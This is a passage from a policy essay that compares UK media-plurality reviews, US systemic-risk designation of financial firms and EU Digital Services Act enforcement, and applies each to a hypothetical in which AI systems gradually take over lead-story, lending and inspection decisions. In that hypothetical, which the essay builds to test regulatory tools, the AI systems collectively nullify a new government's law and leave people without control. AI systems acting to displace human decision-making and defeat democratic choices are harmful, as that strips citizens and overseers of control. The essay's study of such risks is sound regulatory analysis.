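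The culture secretary accepted the plurality finding on 5 June 2018, according to *Public Interest Decisions* (2018) from the culture department (DCMS). He accepted the remedy the same day, according to the CMA's *21st Century Fox / Sky merger inquiry*. Comcast, an American cable company, outbid Fox for Sky in September, so Sky News went to Comcast and Fox never had to carry out the remedy.

### Influence that grows without a merger

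The review happened only because Fox made an offer. If the Murdoch family had gained the same audience by launching its own popular channel, no minister could have ordered a review of whether it had too much influence. The BBC's 42% share was not under review either, although the CMA considered it as background, noting that the BBC owns no newspapers and has stricter duties of impartiality.

An earlier Murdoch bid for Sky, withdrawn in 2011, had made Ofcom doubt that the law was adequate. In June 2012 it recommended reviewing the whole news market every four or five years, in addition to merger reviews. It advised against starting a review whenever a company reached a certain market share, because that would create uncertainty for the industry. A newspaper close to the threshold would also have had a reason to stop attracting readers. The Drum's *Ofcom seeks media ownership reviews every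 four years* (2012) reported that Ofcom did not recommend a fixed limit on ownership because absolute limits leave no room to consider the wider context.

Jeremy Hunt, then culture secretary, worried that long reviews would discourage investment. Ofcom's *Measuring media plurality* (2012) replied that the regulator could finish a review within 12 months. It added that the first might take longer and that imposing remedies would probably require another consultation.

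Governments studied the idea for years without adopting it. In its *Media Plurality Consultation 2013* (2013), the UK government accepted that it had no way to deal with organic change, meaning change without a merger, and promised a better way of measuring plurality. In February 2014 a House of Lords committee also called for regular reviews. The government responded that August by returning to its measurement plan, which the Media Reform Coalition, a campaign group, mocked in *Long Grass Grows Quicker in the Summer*. Ofcom (2015) produced the measurement framework and warned again that steady growth in one company's audience could threaten plurality. But when the CMA reviewed the Fox bid three years later, still only a merger could start an assessment.

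Measuring first was sensible, since a regulator cannot review a market without a way to measure plurality. However, the government could use the resulting method only when a company happened to make a bid.

In 2025 the government extended the merger rules, which had covered newspapers and broadcasters, to online news publishers. The Media Reform Coalition's *Submission to DCMS consultation on updating the media mergers regime* (2024) had called the change long overdue but insufficient. The extension covers publishers that produce news, and it did not add periodic reviews. A chatbot that summarises other publishers' stories fits poorly into rules of this kind, even if it determines which stories millions of people see.

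### The American cap and the European Media Freedom Act

Under a fixed limit in the United States, no company could own television stations that together reached more than 39% of the country's television households. "Reach" meant homes in the areas the stations served, whether or not anyone watched, and stations on certain frequencies counted for only half. Ofcom's reach figures count only people who use a source. The American limit was easier to apply, but it was a weaker measure of influence. The rule also exempted a company that exceeded 39% only because the population in its areas had grown.

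The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, voted 2–1 in August 2026 to abolish the cap. In its final rule (Federal Register, 12 November 2026), the FCC cited "seismic changes" in the media and replaced the cap with case-by-case review of deals it would have prohibited. Republican commissioners said the change would help local stations survive, according to Law360's *FCC Lifts 39% Broadcast Ownership Cap In Controversial Vote*.

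Opponents dispute the FCC's power to repeal the 39% cap on national TV ownership, because Congress set that figure in 2004. Before Thanksgiving they asked the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court to review the repeal and then to suspend it. Jacobson (2026) reports in *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion* that cable and satellite interests filed similar challenges in the D.C. Circuit.

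Since 8 August 2025, article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act has required each EU member state to have a procedure for assessing media mergers that could significantly affect pluralism and editorial independence. The authorities must consider the likely effect on public opinion, including online, and whether the companies could survive without the deal. The article sets no maximum share, and national authorities make the decision.

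Article 22 covers more of online news than the older British rules did, because it can apply to a merger involving a platform that gives people access to media content. An AI company could therefore face a review if it bought a large newspaper group, but not if it became the main source of news for half the country by attracting users, because article 22 also depends on a merger. The Digital Services Act does require the largest platforms to assess risks to "civic discourse" even when there is no merger.

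### Free speech and the survival of newsrooms

Governments can misuse any power over who owns the news. A minister who decides whether to investigate a newspaper owner has an interest in what the newspaper prints, and an owner who wants approval has a reason to please the minister. Case-by-case review increases this risk. *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap* (Manfredi, 2026) reports one expert's warning that repealing the cap would let the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, "shake down" broadcasters.

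One reply is that an ownership rule does not tell anyone what to publish. The US Supreme Court accepted this in 1978, when it upheld an FCC rule against buying both a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community. The evidence that such owners had behaved badly was inconclusive, but the Court wrote that complete factual support for the FCC's prediction was neither possible nor required. Two years later, the plurality in the benzene case demanded much more factual support from OSHA. But the 1978 ruling relied partly on the limited number of broadcast frequencies, so it would not easily support a similar rule for newspapers or AI companies.

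The choice of remedy also affects how much officials oversee journalists. If the CMA had accepted the independent editorial board, officials would have had to keep checking for improper influence in the newsroom. Selling Sky News would have required the state to intervene only once. A fixed cap gives officials even less to decide, which is a good reason to prefer one despite its crudeness. The UK has one such cap, which stops a company with more than 20% of national newspaper circulation from owning 20% or more of a company that holds an ITV licence.

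Critics object on efficiency grounds that news is expensive to produce and mergers can keep struggling newsrooms open. National daily newspapers in the UK lost 35% of their print circulation between 2010 and 2016. Keeping two newspapers under separate owners does little for plurality if both close, and Ofcom concluded in 2012 that running out of money was a greater threat to local media than concentration.

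Plurality rules can take this into account without giving up on plurality. Article 22 requires authorities to consider whether the companies would survive separately, and the CMA preferred a sale to Disney over blocking the deal partly because the sale made Sky News's future more certain. Still, an owner can exaggerate its financial trouble, and a merger that cuts costs by combining two newsrooms may eliminate the independent voice it was meant to preserve.

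### The delegation example

A plurality test could count decisions made by AI systems, but the regulator would have to consider who supplies those systems as well as who owns the newspapers. Suppose a country has 100 newspapers of equal size, each with a different owner, and all of them let AI choose the lead story. Under an ownership test, each owner has only 1% of readers, which raises no concern. But if the newspapers divide their business equally among five AI suppliers, each supplier's models choose the lead story for 20% of readers. The regulator could also count decisions about loans and inspections, weighting each kind of decision by how often AI systems make it and how many people it affects. Ofcom similarly weights news sources by how often people use them.

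The CMA's attention to practical control would also help, because the staff's formal right to overrule the systems means little by year ten.

A regulator that could act only on mergers would be unable to intervene, because each hand-over is an ordinary purchase, not a takeover. It would need the periodic reviews that Ofcom proposed in 2012. In a year-five review, the regulator would find 506,000 hand-overs, half the final number, while some staff could probably still do the work themselves.

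Even then, the test might protect the wrong thing. If the legislature split the five suppliers into 100, each with 1% of the market, the country would pass almost any plurality test. The new government would still fail to keep its promise, because a plurality rule spreads control among owners and rests on the assumption that people are making the decisions.

The legislature could instead treat all AI systems as one voice and require people to keep a sufficient share of the decisions. In year ten, AI would choose every lead story, so the country would clearly fail this requirement. The suppliers would object that competing systems are not one voice, and the regulator would need evidence that they behave alike. It would have some evidence, because the systems of thousands of separate firms together cancelled the effect of the new government's law.

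## Systemic-risk designation of financial companies in the United States

Since 2010, a council of US regulators has been able to put a financial company under federal supervision because trouble there might spread to the rest of the economy, even if the company is profitable and has broken no rule. This decision, called designation, places extra duties on a named company because of its size or importance. The council can act without a merger, whereas British media law could not reach an owner whose influence grew without one. The council designated four companies, and by the end of 2018 all four were no longer designated.

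### How trouble spreads

Systemic risk is the risk that losses spread from one financial company to another until the system can no longer lend, insure and make payments, and the wider economy suffers. It can build up while every company looks safe to its own supervisor.

Losses spread most directly when a failing company owes money to others, but they also spread through prices. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of bonds, bought with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of loans, and its lenders let it hold at most $10 of bonds for every $1 of its own money. If the bonds lose 5% of their value, the fund's own stake halves to $5 million. That supports only $50 million of bonds, so the fund has to sell $45 million. One fund can do this easily, but if 50 funds own the same bonds and all sell at once, the price falls again and forces another round of sales. Fear makes losses spread faster,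 because a company that relies on short-term loans can fail within days once lenders doubt it, whether or not they are right.

The insurer American International Group (AIG) suffered from all of this in 2008. One of its units had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. When the securities fell in price and rating agencies downgraded AIG, its contracts required it to hand over tens of billions of dollars in collateral that it did not have. On 16 September, the day after the downgrade and the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in return for nearly 80% of the company. The government eventually committed about $182 billion. By the end of 2012 it had recovered its money and made about $23 billion more, but nobody could count on that in September 2008. If AIG had collapsed, banks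 in several countries would have shared the losses.

### Measuring one company's contribution

The economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed a widely used measure in *CoVaR* (2016). It starts from value at risk, or VaR, the loss that a company exceeds in only a small share of weeks, such as one in 20. CoVaR is the same figure for the whole financial system, calculated for weeks when a particular company is in a given condition. The company's contribution is the difference between two such figures:

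ΔCoVaR = CoVaR(system, when the company's loss equals its VaR) − CoVaR(system, when the company has a median week)

In words, it is how much worse the system's bad weeks look when the company is in trouble than when it is doing normally. Here are two invented companies, with losses as a percentage of market value:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own one-in-20 loss (VaR) | 4% | 8% |
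| System's one-in-20 loss when the company has a median week | 3% | 3% |
| System's one-in-20 loss when the company's loss equals its VaR | 7% | 4% |
| ΔCoVaR | 4 points | 1 point |

The financial system does much worse when company A is in trouble than when company B is, perhaps because other companies lend to A or own the same assets. A supervisor who examined each company by itself would worry about B, because its own losses are twice as large as A's.

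ΔCoVaR also avoids part of the problem with dividing up vehicle emissions. If A split into ten identical companies whose percentage losses still moved together, each would still have a ΔCoVaR of 4 points, so the split would not hide the danger. But a regulator who converts the result into dollars multiplies it by each company's size, which makes each of the ten look a tenth as important.

Adrian and Brunnermeier acknowledge that ΔCoVaR does not establish cause. Company A and the rest of the financial system might do badly in the same weeks because falling house prices hurt both. A court that wanted proof that Company A caused a loss would be right to reject the measure. ΔCoVaR is more useful for choosing which companies to examine.

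### Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC, or the Council) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Its ten voting members are the Treasury secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight federal financial agencies and an independent insurance expert. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), Congress wanted regulators to look beyond their separate responsibilities, because gaps between those responsibilities had made it harder to respond before the 2008 crisis. The Council designates companies for supervision by the Federal Reserve but does not supervise them itself.

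Designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the Council's serving members, including the Treasury secretary, who therefore has a veto. Under Section 113, the Council may designate a company if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability, or if its size, interconnectedness or mix of activities could do so. The second ground does not depend on the company getting into difficulty.

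Council members must consider ten listed factors and any other risk-related factor they think appropriate. The list includes how much the company has borrowed, how far it depends on short-term loans, its dealings with other large financial companies, its importance as a source of credit, and whether another agency already regulates it. None of the factors is a breach of the law. The responsible party is the company that the Council names, and the harmful event is one that "could" happen.

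The Council can use section 113 to designate only companies that get at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities or hold at least 85% of their assets in them. Its duties include identifying risks that arise outside the financial industry, but it could not designate a software supplier under this section, even if every bank depended on it.

The Federal Reserve sets standards for designated companies. These can cover how much capital and cash a company holds, how much it may lend to a single borrower, and how it would wind itself up without a rescue. The Federal Reserve can enforce them as it would against a bank holding company. The company gets a hearing before the final vote and has 30 days to sue afterwards. The Council must reconsider every designation at least once a year, so a company that becomes less risky can have its designation removed.

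Large banking groups come under similar rules automatically. Congress could have set a simple size threshold for other financial companies too, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the same amount of assets does not mean the same thing in every industry. The EU has accepted similarly crude thresholds in other fields. It designates online platforms by number of users and identifies AI models that need extra rules by computing power.

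### Four designations, and what happened to them

Under guidance it adopted in 2012, the Council first looked for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. It then studied a smaller group in more depth. It designated three insurers and one lender:

| Company | Designated | Designation ended | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
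| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

MetLife, a large life insurer, challenged its designation in court and won. In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the designation was arbitrary and capricious, the legal term for a decision made without adequate reasons.

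The Council had assumed that MetLife was in distress and then asked what would follow, which is a natural way to read a statute about what distress "could" do. But in 2012 it had written that some of its factors, including borrowing and reliance on short-term funding, would help it judge how vulnerable a company was to distress. Collyer held that the Council had abandoned this approach without acknowledging or explaining the change. She also faulted it for describing how MetLife's troubles might reach other companies without estimating how much those companies would lose or showing that the losses would destabilise markets.

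Her other main objection was that the Council had refused to weigh cost at all. The year before, the Supreme Court had ruled in a case about power station pollution that a reasonable agency normally considers cost before it decides to regulate. Collyer applied the same principle to the Council, and added that expensive new rules might themselves weaken MetLife. The Council would have struggled to produce a good estimate, though, because the Federal Reserve had not settled what standards a designated insurer would face.

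Her complaint about the change of approach is fair, since MetLife had prepared its defence based on the published guidance. The demand for projected losses is harder to satisfy. Forecasting them would require predicting which assets a distressed MetLife would sell, at what prices and in what market conditions, all of which are unpredictable because the danger comes largely from panic. OSHA could at least study workers who had breathed benzene for decades, but large insurers rarely collapse, and each collapse happens under different conditions.

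The government appealed, but dropped the appeal in 2018 after a change of administration, so no higher court decided whether Collyer was right.

GE Capital's exit is the best evidence that designation can work. The company sold $272 billion of assets, cut its short-term funding by 86% and reorganised before the Council released it, although its parent, General Electric, also had commercial reasons to shrink its finance business. Prudential's exit is harder to defend, because the company had more assets when it was released than when it was designated. The Council blacked out much of the evidence in its 66-page explanation, and the Congressional Research Service found that much of the rest suggested Prudential was no less important than before.

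The Federal Reserve proposed standards for designated non-bank companies but never finished them, so none of the four had to comply. No public record shows the Council beginning to consider another company since 2014. The Congressional Research Service suggests that four designations were too few to survive politically, since each company could argue that it had been singled out while its competitors were not designated. Because three of the four were insurers, the industry could also portray designation as a federal intrusion into a business that Congress had left to the states.

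In 2012 the Council designated eight clearing and payment systems, which settle trades and transfers between financial companies, and all eight remain designated. They kept their existing regulators and faced requirements close to the ones they already met, so they had much less to object to.

### Regulating companies or activities

The alternative to designating individual companies is to regulate a dangerous activity wherever it occurs. If funds promise investors their money back at once but hold assets that take weeks to sell, a regulator can write one rule for all of them without deciding which are large enough to threaten the country's financial stability. The Council's preference between the two approaches has changed with each administration.

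The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2019) prioritized an activities-based approach and made designating individual companies a last resort. The Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) removed that order of priority and let the Council choose between the two. On 25 March 2026, the Council's members voted unanimously to propose restoring most of the 2019 approach and explained their reasons in the Federal Register (2026).

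| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try regulating activities first | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weigh costs and benefits before designating | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess how likely the company is to get into distress | Yes | No | Yes |
| Size of threat needed | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of finance's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

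The proposal also gives companies another chance to avoid designation. After a preliminary review, the Council would tell the company or its regulators how they could reduce the danger, and would generally expect them to do so within 180 days. The Council would also consider obstacles to economic growth as possible risks to stability, so it might count a burdensome regulation as one of those risks. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the new guidance would be harder to reverse. The 2023 Council kept its analytical method in a separate document that it could change freely, whereas the proposal would put the method in an appendix that the Council has promised not to amend without first asking for public comment.

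The proposal was not yet final at the Council's 15 July meeting. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) says that members would keep working toward a final version. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that the votes at the 29 September meeting were on the budget and the minutes.

#### The case for activities

An activity can be dangerous even if no company doing it is large. The 50 funds with the same bonds might all be too small to designate, yet together they could start a crash. A rule for the activity would cover them all. It would also stop business from moving from a designated company to a rival that can offer the same product without the extra costs. Travis Hill, who heads the agency that insures bank deposits, told his fellow Council members that designation inevitably means "picking winners and losers".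 He also doubted that rules designed for big banks would work for other kinds of company, as American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reported. Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said that designation was flawed from the start, though only Congress could fix it. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026).

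The weakness of the activities approach is that the Council cannot carry it out on its own. It can place a company under supervision, but it can only recommend that another agency regulate an activity. If no agency has the authority, the Council can only ask Congress to act. It has used its formal power to recommend rules only once, in 2012, for money market funds. The Congressional Research Service found that agencies had adopted almost no activity-based rules against systemic risk since 2019, when the Council made them its first choice.

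#### The case for designating companies

Some dangers come from the way activities combine inside one company. AIG lost cash on its protection contracts while another part of the group was losing billions on a programme that lent out its insurers' securities. A separate rule for each activity might have allowed both, and only someone looking at the whole company would have seen that they could drain its cash at once. Supporters of designation therefore want a supervisor for the whole group before a crisis begins. In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, the group joined Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and the Sierra Club in objecting that the new obstacles would make it harder to designate risky firms.

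The legal scholars Jeremy Kress, Patricia McCoy and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *Regulating Entities and Activities* (2019) that policymakers were wrong to treat activity-based rules and designation as substitutes. Activity-based rules address risks that many companies take at once, while designation addresses a company whose own collapse would do the damage. They thought the United States was especially badly placed to rely on activity-based rules alone, because it divides authority over finance among so many agencies. The lack of new rules since 2019 supports their argument. The Council does not really disagree in principle, since in its 2023 guidance it expected to handle most risks through other regulators, and its 2026 proposal keeps designation in reserve. The practical question is how long the Council must wait, and how much it must prove, before it can designate a company.

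#### How likely, and at what cost?

The 2026 proposal follows the MetLife ruling by having regulators consider how likely a company is to fail and what designation would cost. This is sensible, because a company that is almost certain never to fail may not be worth the expense of supervising. But the answer can depend on a probability that nobody knows. Suppose a company's collapse would cost the economy $1 trillion, and designation would prevent it at a cost of $300 million a year. Designation is then worthwhile if the chance of collapse is above 0.03% a year, or about one in 3,300. Few people could say whether a healthy insurer's chance is one in 1,000, which would justify designation, or one in 10,000, which would not, and even AIG had the highest possible credit rating until 2005.

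In 2023 the Council gave another reason not to assess how likely a company was to get into distress. If it announced that distress was likely, lenders and customers might rush to withdraw their money and so bring the distress about. The 2026 proposal is meant to reduce this problem. The Council would study what could cause distress and how much designation would help, but would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely. It would also consider benefits and costs that it could not quantify.

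The members concede that trying an activities-based approach first and weighing costs may delay action in cases where designation would have worked better. Delay is a serious drawback when a company can fail as quickly as AIG, which went from downgrade to rescue in a day. The Council could still skip some of the usual procedure in an emergency, but a supervisor would then have little time to make the company hold more cash. The stricter test is most useful for preventing unnecessary designations in calm years, when designation would also do the most good.

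### The delegation example

A legislature could copy section 113 and replace the threat to financial stability with a threat to people's ability to change outcomes by voting. The five AI suppliers would be obvious candidates for designation. If they divide the market equally, each would supply the AI used in about 202,400 recurring decisions by year ten. If one went bankrupt, the housing inspectorate and thousands of firms might have nobody left who could do the work.

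However, a regulator that concentrated on failure might make the dependence worse. The obvious safeguard would be a plan to move a bankrupt supplier's customers to the other four overnight, but if decisions continued without interruption, people would have even less reason to keep the skills to make them themselves. A better plan would require every customer to work without AI for one week a year, which would keep at least some staff in practice.

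But in the example no supplier fails. Delegation spreads because the systems work well and firms copy their competitors' success. ΔCoVaR would miss this because it compares a company's bad weeks with its ordinary ones, and people in this country lose their influence during the ordinary weeks.

The regulator would do better to designate companies based on their size and activities, since that ground requires no distress. It could also regulate the activity itself by forbidding any body or firm to hand over a decision that none of its remaining staff could make unaided. That rule would reach all 50,400 bodies and firms, including those too small to designate. If the regulator could only recommend the rule, as the Council would have to, it would need to persuade agencies that had already handed over many of their own decisions. And if it had to weigh costs and benefits first, it could estimate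 the dollar value of cheaper loans much more easily than the harm of an election that changes nothing.

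## Systemic risks of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, sets rules for online platforms and search engines and puts extra duties on the largest ones. The EU now supervises 28 designated services, largely because it only has to count a service's users to designate it. American regulators designated four financial companies as systemically important in 2013 and 2014 and have designated none since. Companies designated under the EU law must look for risks to public debate and elections, among other things. No final decision has yet punished a company for neglecting this duty.

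### From designation to a fine

The extra duties apply to services that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates each one as a very large online platform or a very large online search engine, and does not have to find that the service is dangerous or has broken a rule. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining systemic risk*, counts 19 services in the first round of designations in April 2023, including Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The Commission added WhatsApp in January 2026 because its Channels feature, which lets people broadcast to followers, had 51.7 million users.

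Several companies have challenged their designation in court. Zalando and Amazon both lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. The pornography site Stripchat lost in October 2026, although the Commission had already dropped its designation.

Article 34 requires each designated company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that come from the design, functioning or use of its service. Here, unlike in finance, the term means harm that one large service may do to the public. The AI Act gives it a third meaning, tied to the most capable AI models. The Digital Services Act sorts these risks into four categories:

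- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and media pluralism
- "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security"
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being

The company must examine how its recommender system, content moderation, terms of service, advertising and use of data affect each risk. It must also consider differences between countries and deliberate manipulation, for example by networks of fake accounts. It must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

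Under article 35, the company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks it has found. It might change what its recommender system promotes, check users' ages or label AI-generated videos.

An independent auditor checks the company's compliance every year, and the company publishes both the audit and the risk assessment. The company must also give researchers access to data and explain its algorithms to regulators. These duties give regulators some of the access that Cohen and colleagues found American agencies lack.

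If the Commission suspects a breach, it can request information, open formal proceedings and issue a preliminary finding, to which the company may reply. A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, with further penalties if the company does not comply. ByteDance, TikTok's parent, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, and at that level its maximum fine would be about $11 billion. A company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments before the final decision. The Commission cannot easily ban a service, because a ban requires a court's involvement and something close to a refusal to remove illegal content.

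### What "foreseeable" changes

The civic discourse category protects public debate itself, which Smuha would call a societal interest. Having an interest this widely shared counted against the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*, but the Digital Services Act bases a duty on it that a public authority enforces.

Because the wording covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, the Commission can find a breach without a harmful event. Suppose a video platform plans to show its users more political clips from accounts they do not follow. If the company can foresee that sellers of fake engagement will exploit the change, and the effect could be critical, it must assess the risk before the launch, and it breaks the law by skipping the assessment even if no fake accounts appear.

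The Commission has to show only that a company failed to study or reduce a risk arising from its own service, not that its platform changed anyone's vote. Under the Digital Services Act, the company does the first study and the Commission can fine it for doing that study badly, whereas EPA had to do the scientific work itself before it could regulate greenhouse gases.

"Foreseeable" must still have limits, or companies would have to assess every remote possibility. A platform could borrow EPA's argument about car exhaust and say that the causal chain from a recommended video to an election result is too long. No fine for harm to civic discourse has yet come before the EU courts, so nobody knows how long a chain they would accept.

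### Enforcement to date

By early December 2026 the Commission had fined three companies a total of €870 million. This table sorts the Commission's main cases by the duty at issue.

| Duty | Company and date | Subject | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | X, December 2025 | Verification badges, advertising records, data for researchers | €120 million fine |
| Transparency | TikTok, October 2025 | Data for researchers | Preliminary finding |
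| Transparency | TikTok, December 2025 | Advertising records | Binding commitments |
| Handling reports and complaints | Meta, November 2026 | Reporting illegal content, challenging moderation | Binding commitments |
| Protecting minors | TikTok, July 2026 | Privacy of children's accounts | Preliminary finding |
| Risk assessment | Temu, May 2026 | Illegal products | €200 million fine |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | AliExpress, July 2026 | Illegal products | €550 million fine |
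| Risk assessment and mitigation | TikTok, February 2026 | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Meta, July 2026 | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | TikTok, November 2026 | "Rabbit holes" | Preliminary finding |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Meta, December 2026 | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | TikTok, opened December 2024 | Romania's presidential election | Under investigation |

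The fine against X did not concern risk assessment, but it may still help protect public debate, because outside researchers need data from X to find out who is manipulating discussion there.

Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, was the first company fined for a poor risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. The Commission hired testers to shop there anonymously. A very high percentage of the chargers they bought failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could suffocate a child. Temu had also failed to study how its recommendations and paid influencers might spread such products. The Commission did not base its decision on an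 injury to any particular customer.

Two months later the Commission fined AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, €550 million for failing both to assess and to reduce similar risks. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible: "scale is not an excuse". Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) reported that AliExpress had not realistically assessed whether it employed enough people to review suspect products. The fine was the largest under the Act at the time, and DW reported that AliExpress planned to appeal.

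The preliminary findings mostly concern children, vulnerable adults and targets of fraud. In February 2026 the Commission objected to TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, preliminarily finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed how they could harm users' physical and mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). A TikTok spokesperson told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false" (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission made a preliminary finding about addictive design against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

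On 3 December the Commission addressed scam advertisements on Meta's services. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these advertisements had appeared billions of times on users' screens in the EU. Some used AI-generated images of public figures who seemed to have grown rich from an investment. The Commission thinks Meta did not properly study the scammers' methods or do enough to detect the fake accounts they used.

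No final decision has rested on civic discourse, and enforcement has moved towards harms whose victims are easier to identify. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a post for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, also singles out children's safety and addictive design. The choice is understandable, because a laboratory can test a charger against a legal safety limit and a fraud victim can say how much money is missing. Civic discourse has no such limit, and some people would see any fine for damaging it as punishment for a political opinion.

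But the Commission still pursues harms that accumulate over many events. Its preliminary November finding against TikTok concerns "rabbit holes", which form when the app responds to a user's interest in, say, videos about sadness by recommending more and more of them. One such video does little damage, but the Commission is concerned about endless repetition. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* attributes this repetition to the design of the recommender system. The harm is diffuse, but all the small acts come from one company and affect one user at a time, which makes it much easier to regulate than a harm to which thousands of companies contribute.

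### TikTok and Romania's election

The investigation most directly concerned with civic discourse began after Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024. Romanian authorities sent the Commission classified documents describing large disinformation campaigns on TikTok, allegedly amplified by bots. In early December the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve information about risks to elections and civic discourse, as JURIST's *European Commission orders TikTok to retain information following controversial Romanian election* (2024) reported. Romania's Constitutional Court then annulled the result.

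The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December. It had read declassified Romanian intelligence reports, TikTok's risk assessments for 2023 and 2024, and some of the company's internal documents, according to The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024). TikTok later disclosed that a network of 27,217 accounts, operating through a seller of fake engagement, had tried to promote Georgescu and the AUR party with mass comments.

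Nearly 22 months after opening its TikTok case, the Commission was still asking the company for evidence, whereas the Temu case took 19 months from opening to fine. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 8 October 2026 that the Commission only wants to make sure that an election result reflects the voters' choice, not to decide who should win. He added that other European elections might supply further evidence.

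Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reports that Dan Barna, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, complained in January 2026 that the damage had already happened and that Europe needed "rapid response mechanisms, not post-factum findings". He is right that a decision two years after a vote comes too late to help that vote. However, letting officials change a platform's recommendations in the middle of a campaign would also be dangerous, and the duty to foresee risks was supposed to make such interventions less necessary. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (2024) cautions that nobody can know whether stronger measures would have changed the result. The Commission could decide the case without knowing this, by asking whether TikTok had properly assessed the danger of fake accounts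 before the election and taken reasonable steps against them.

### ChatGPT and the 2026 risk reports

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold for designation. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the total number of designated services after that round at 28.

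The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Act and regards it as a search engine partly because it can answer questions, according to Search Engine Journal. The category was not an obvious fit, since the chatbot can also write software and talk with users about their day-to-day problems. The designation covers ChatGPT and not every product built on OpenAI's models, so a bank does not come under the Act just by using one of those models to assess loans. OpenAI has until around the end of 2026 to comply and complete its first risk assessment.

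Other companies' reports already give generative AI much more attention than before. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most reports described it as an emerging threat in 2025, but in 2026 they discuss it in connection with nearly every kind of harm. Google added the risks that people will turn to AI when thinking about suicide and form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. AliExpress reported that AI had made fake reviews harder to tell from real ones. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically, but it is unclear how many AI-generated videos went unlabelled.

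X acknowledged that AI makes sexual images of real people easier to fake, but wrote mostly about images that people create elsewhere and post on X. The Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, produced such images without the subjects' consent.

These are risks of deception, abuse or psychological harm. The Act would also let the Commission ask about slower effects, such as whether voters who get most of their political information from one chatbot gradually hear fewer points of view. This can happen even if none of the chatbot's answers are false. ChatGPT's first assessment will be a good opportunity to ask about it.

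### Vague terms and lawful speech

One objection to the Act is that nobody can say what counts as a negative effect on civic discourse. People can disagree about whether an angry argument about immigration damages public debate or is a healthy part of it. A company that could be fined 6% of its turnover has a strong reason to suppress lawful posts that officials might dislike. The lack of fair notice is more serious here than in the LabMD case, because it affects political speech.

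Defenders can reply that the duty concerns a service's design and does not make the Commission a judge of individual posts. A company that removes too much also creates a risk under the Act, because free expression is one of the rights it must protect. Article 35 also requires the company to consider how its remedies affect those rights. The cases so far support this defence, because they concern unsafe goods, scams and the mechanics of scrolling.

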